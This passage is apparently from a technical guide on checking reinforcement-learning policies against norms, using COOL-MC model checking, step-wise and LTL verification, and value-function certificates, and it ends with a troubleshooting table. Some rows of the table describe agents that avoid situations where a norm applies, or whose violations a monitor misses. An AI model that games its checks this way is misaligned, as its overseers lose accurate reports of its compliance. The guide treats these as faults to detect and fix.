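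1. The engineer describes the environment in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, and writes the property to check as a temporal formula.
2. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the network to find its action and adds every state that can follow.
3. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear.
4. A model checker called Storm computes the probability that the formula is true.

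In the check for shortages, only 5,209 of the full model's 1,684,220 states were reachable under the trained policy. Gross found a 2.9% probability that the blood bank would run out of platelets within 200 steps under this policy, compared with about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the best possible policy. Confirming a probability that low by sampling would take about ten billion episodes without a shortage.

The method also works for questions about the order of events. Gross calculated a 1.5% probability that the stock would run out without first falling below five units, so about half of all shortages would come without that warning.

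A second paper with the same short title, *COOL-MC* (2026), applies the tool to a policy for maintaining three bridges. The policy's neural network has four layers of 512 neurons, and the full model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. For four properties, the tool built chains of 5,174 to 27,856 states, taking 6.5 to 56.6 seconds for each. The trained policy let a bridge fail with a probability of 3.55%, although a policy with no failures exists.

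### Model checking with norms

Neither paper deals with legal or social norms, but an engineer could apply the same method to them by adding the monitors to the PRISM model. COOL-MC requires a policy that depends only on the current state. A policy trained on enlarged states meets this condition because its input includes the monitors' states.

If the monitor resets after a violation, it leaves *breached* immediately, so no state remains for the formula to detect. The engineer can add a bit that records whether a violation occurred on the last step. Alternatively, the engineer can assign a value of 1 to each violation in the model and use a model checker to compute the expected undiscounted number of violations, which training does not optimise.

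Adding monitors can also bring back the state-space explosion, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Restricting the chain to reachable states helps if the policy uses few combinations of monitor states. With ten tools, an agent that always returns one tool before borrowing another reaches at most 11 of the 1,024 combinations. In an environment with 1,000 states, the chain then has at most 11,000 states instead of 1,024,000. An agent that collects tools in any order and returns them all at the end may reach every combination, in which case the restriction saves nothing.

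The result is also only as accurate as the model. The original version of the tool, described in *COOL-MC* (2022), takes a training environment and a separate PRISM model and assumes no formal relation between them. If the two differ, the calculated probability may not apply to the training environment, let alone the real one. The engineer should compare the model's predictions with simulated runs for events that occur often enough to be counted.

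COOL-MC also requires a finite model and a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. PPO normally learns probabilities for several actions, so the engineer must decide whether the deployed agent will sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action, and check that version. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers policies that sample. The chain for such a policy has to include the results of every action the policy might take, which can make the chain much larger.

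### Other ways to verify a policy

An engineer without a model of the environment can still check individual decisions. Marzari and colleagues call this "step-wise" verification, which tests whether any input in a given range makes the network output a forbidden action. The engineer can also use it for some history-dependent norms, because the monitor's state is one of the inputs. For the workshop, the engineer would fix that input to *owing*, let the others vary, and search for a case in which the network outputs the action of leaving.

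If the search covers all possible inputs and finds no violation, the agent never leaves while the monitor is in *owing*, but it might still wait forever without returning the tool. The search may also find violations on inputs that never occur in practice, such as one that puts the agent in two places at once. Checking whole runs avoids these false alarms but is less well developed, and Marzari and colleagues note that no standard benchmarks exist for it.

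Agents that learn their own memory are harder to check, because a hidden vector can take infinitely many values. Marzari and colleagues list checking such agents as an open problem, partly because it is hard to determine which hidden vectors can actually occur. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a method for networks with and without memory. It can check any formula of linear temporal logic in environments that linear inequalities can describe or approximate. In tests on standard reinforcement-learning environments, it was up to ten times faster than earlier methods on properties with a time limit. For properties without a time limit, no algorithm can give an answer in every case. The method also requires a formula to be true on every possible run, so the check fails if any run contains a violation the agent cannot avoid, however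 unlikely that run is.

For environments with continuous states, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group states together and calculate bounds on the probabilities. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, instead look for a function that proves compliance. Suppose the norm is that the agent must eventually return every tool. The engineer gives a reward of 1 on every step when the agent owes nothing, and defines

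W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of state s under the trained policy. At γ = 0.9, an agent that is three steps from returning its last tool has W = 2.71. This falls to 1.9, then 1, then 0 as it approaches the rack. If W falls by at least some fixed amount on average from every state in which the agent owes a tool, the agent returns its tools with probability 1.

The theorem also covers infinite state spaces, but Abate and colleagues have tested it only on a small grid world. The proof requires the condition to be true in every state the agent can reach, so a neural network's estimate of V is not enough unless someone checks that it meets the condition in all of those states. The method also can't certify a policy that has even a small chance of breaking the norm.

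### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's count is wrong on a short trace | A faulty reset, or labels that occur on the same step | Correct the transition and repeat all the trace tests |
| Violations appear at the start of a run without a trigger | The monitor kept its state from the previous run | Return every monitor to its initial state before each run |
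| There are few violations but also few triggers | The agent avoids situations in which the norm applies | Start test runs with the duty already in force |
| There are few violations, but the agent fails at its task | The penalties are too high, the ranking of norms is too strict, or training got stuck | Compare with another learning algorithm, then adjust the penalties or the ranking |
| Runs are long and the agent makes no progress | The agent earns rewards for compliance, or is postponing a penalty | Penalise violations instead, and add a small cost for each step |
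| The agent breaks norms whose deadlines are far away | Discounting makes the penalty too small, or the agent has not linked the penalty to its cause | Raise γ or the penalty in the first case, and use reward shaping in the second |
| The monitor reports compliance, but human reviewers find violations | The detector misses labels | Measure the detector's errors, and use exact labels for penalties where possible |
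| Some trained policies comply and others do not | Training is unstable | Test each policy separately, and test again after retraining |
| The model checker and the simulator give different violation rates | The model is wrong, or violations are too rare to appear in the sample | Compare common events first, then simulate more runs |
| The model checker runs out of memory | The policy reaches too many combinations of monitor states | Check fewer norms at a time, or estimate the probability by sampling |
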